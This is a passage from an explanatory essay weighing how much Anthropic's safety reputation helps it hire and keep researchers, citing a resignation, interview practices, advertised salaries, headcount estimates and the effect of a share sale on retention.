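There is little direct evidence. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to the website The State of AI. He resigned on 8 September, and wrote that AI companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He told The Wall Street Journal that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. The reputation that helped Anthropic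 recruit him wasn't enough to keep him, because he also cared about what the company was building.

Anthropic tries to hire people who would put safety before money. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* describes reports that Anthropic asks candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. An anonymous candidate said they would not be happy, although nobody has verified that account. Candidates who want the job can guess which answer the interviewer prefers, so their answers probably reveal less than their later behaviour would.

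High pay makes it hard to tell how much Anthropic's reputation helps it recruit. The company says in its prospectus that competition for qualified staff is exceptionally intense, and it advertises salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for senior software engineers, according to Free Press Journal. People might accept such a job from any leading developer. The effect of reputation would be clearer if researchers turned down better offers to work at Anthropic, or accepted lower pay there than they would from a rival with equally good models and equally promising shares.

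Lower pay alone wouldn't cover much of the safety cost. The prospectus gives a headcount of about 5,300, according to thezvi, though Free Press Journal estimates more than 2,500. Even if all 5,300 earned $600,000 a year, the middle of the advertised range, a 10% saving on salaries would be about $320 million, or less than 1% of the company's revenue over the previous 12 months. The quality of the researchers matters much more, especially if a few make discoveries that save billions of dollars in computing.

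If the reputation helps keep existing staff, the share sale may weaken that effect. Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the company's mission. An employee who joined for the mission and is now rich can afford to leave as soon as they doubt it, while one who cares mainly about money has a reason to stay until their remaining shares vest.
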